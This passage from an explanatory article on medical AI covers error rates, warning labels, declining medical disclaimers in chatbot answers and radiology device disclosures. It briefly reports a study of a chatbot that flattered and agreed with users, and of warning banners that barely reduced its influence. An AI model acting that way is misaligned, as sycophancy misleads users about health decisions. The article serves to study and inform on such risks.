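The 20% is also not the error rate of any one model, because each model was tested on only one image and was either right or wrong about it. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that reads a single scan correctly could still be wrong as often as 95% of the time. The researchers left out a radiologist's reading as the reference standard because they did not want companies to quote accuracy comparisons selectively. Critics of those companies could misuse the 20% in the same way.

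The study is still useful as a report of a single case. The researchers chose an easy scan to see whether the models met a minimum standard, so a mistake on it is a good reason to test that model further. Mistaking a blocked artery for bleeding is also serious, because doctors often treat a blocked artery with clot-dissolving drugs, which they would withhold from a patient with bleeding. An accurate summary that readers would not mistake for an error rate would be "We showed five chatbots one head scan. One mistook a blocked artery for bleeding."

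### What general warnings achieve

Many chatbots display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes". It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart. If the collapsed-lung system carried the same notice, a doctor would know that some of the 10,000 answers were wrong but not which ones to check.

"Check every 'yes'" would be much more useful. The doctor would look again at 670 X-rays, which contain 490 of the system's 510 errors. The other 20 errors are the missed collapsed lungs, which do more harm, so the doctor also needs the instruction about patients with symptoms.

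Vague labels seem to have little effect on users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a text chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. A banner that only identified it as an AI had no detectable effect on how they judged it. Banners that warned of the flattery or its effects on users made people rate the chatbot somewhat lower but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

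More detailed warnings can reduce trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (November 2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues reported an experiment with 500 people about using chatbots for health questions. The comparison group saw only a generic notice, while the other participants first read a series of cards about specific risks. Some cards related the risks to health, and some explained how language models produce them. Everyone then worked through five prepared conversations on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

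The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the comparison group trusted chatbots more than the average person who read the cards did. Cards about health lowered trust further than general ones. But overall the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Among participants who did well on a short test of AI knowledge, those who read the cards were more confident about this than those who saw only the generic notice. Among participants who least enjoy analytical thinking, those who read the cards were less confident.

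Lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the chatbot too much, and it can lead them to ignore correct answers. Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions were right. Every group received a warning, so the experiment can't show how the generic notice compares with no warning. The conversations contained no images, and people may react differently to a chatbot that comments on their own X-ray.

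Users seem to prefer instructions. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of people who use generative AI, respondents disliked general statements about inaccuracy and liked phrases such as "double-check for accuracy". Most already knew that AI makes mistakes, so the survey's guidance is not to repeat the warning with every prompt. A clear notice is still reasonable for new users. However, the fact that people like a phrase doesn't show that they check more answers after reading it, and "double-check" is of little help to a patient who can't read an X-ray. That patient could follow an instruction such as "Ask your doctor to look at this image before you change any treatment".

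### Whether medical disclaimers are disappearing

Models can also include a warning in the answer itself. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often they do. They sent 500 medical questions and 1,500 images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin), each three times, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor.

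The study, later published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for text questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for images. Morton quotes the same percentages in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

The text figure for 2025 matches the results for individual models, but the image figure does not:

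| Model from 2025 | Text questions | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% | 26.9% | 68.8% | 26.0% |

The text column averages just under 1%, as reported. The three image columns average about 10%, ten times the published 1.05%. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have fallen by about half since 2023, rather than 95%, and one Google model gave nearly all of those that remained. The conclusion that most of the 2025 models gave almost no disclaimers still holds.

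The yearly averages also cover different sets of models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. OpenAI's models give better evidence of a decline. Their rate on mammograms fell from 34% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2023 to 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% for successive versions of GPT-4o in 2024.

Other studies have found very different rates. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on back pain, found disclaimers in 207 of 250 answers to text questions but only 14 of 50 answers about images. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 gave none on the images. The rate depends on the prompts and on what counts as a disclaimer, so a single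 percentage can't describe how often AI models warn patients.

Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers in all medical answers, worded to reflect how serious the case is. The models already did this to some extent. GPT-4 Turbo added a disclaimer to 52% of the mammograms in the most suspicious category, compared with 34% of all mammograms. But a model isn't necessarily more likely to misread a serious case than a harmless one. A warning that became stronger as the model's chance of error rose would be more useful to someone deciding what to check, provided the developer had tested that the warnings tracked errors this way.

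### What developers and device makers disclose

Developers of general models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4V includes a Be My Eyes warning that helps consumers by naming tasks to avoid, such as reading prescriptions, though the warning gives no error counts. A card can't include an error rate for each hospital's task because a general model has too many uses, and the rate would also depend on the hospital's prompt and patients.

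Makers of medical devices can be specific because each device has a stated purpose, but many are not. *How AI should be used in radiology* examined the intended-use statements of 139 commercial AI products and found disclaimers in 56 of them. In 13, the disclaimer seemed to contradict the product's claims. One chest CT tool was supposed to help the user confirm whether lesions were present, but according to its statement, it did not directly generate any potential findings. Six products had disclaimers such as "not for diagnostic use" although their makers claimed they helped with diagnosis, triage or risk scores. A radiologist can't tell from such a statement whether to act on the product's output, and the statement may mainly protect the maker from blame.

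European law will require makers of high-risk systems to state how accurate those systems are, but the statement could be as uninformative as "94.9%". Buyers should ask for the number of true positives, false positives, misses and correct "no" answers behind that figure. The maker of a yes-or-no system needed all four counts to calculate its accuracy, so it has no good reason to withhold them.
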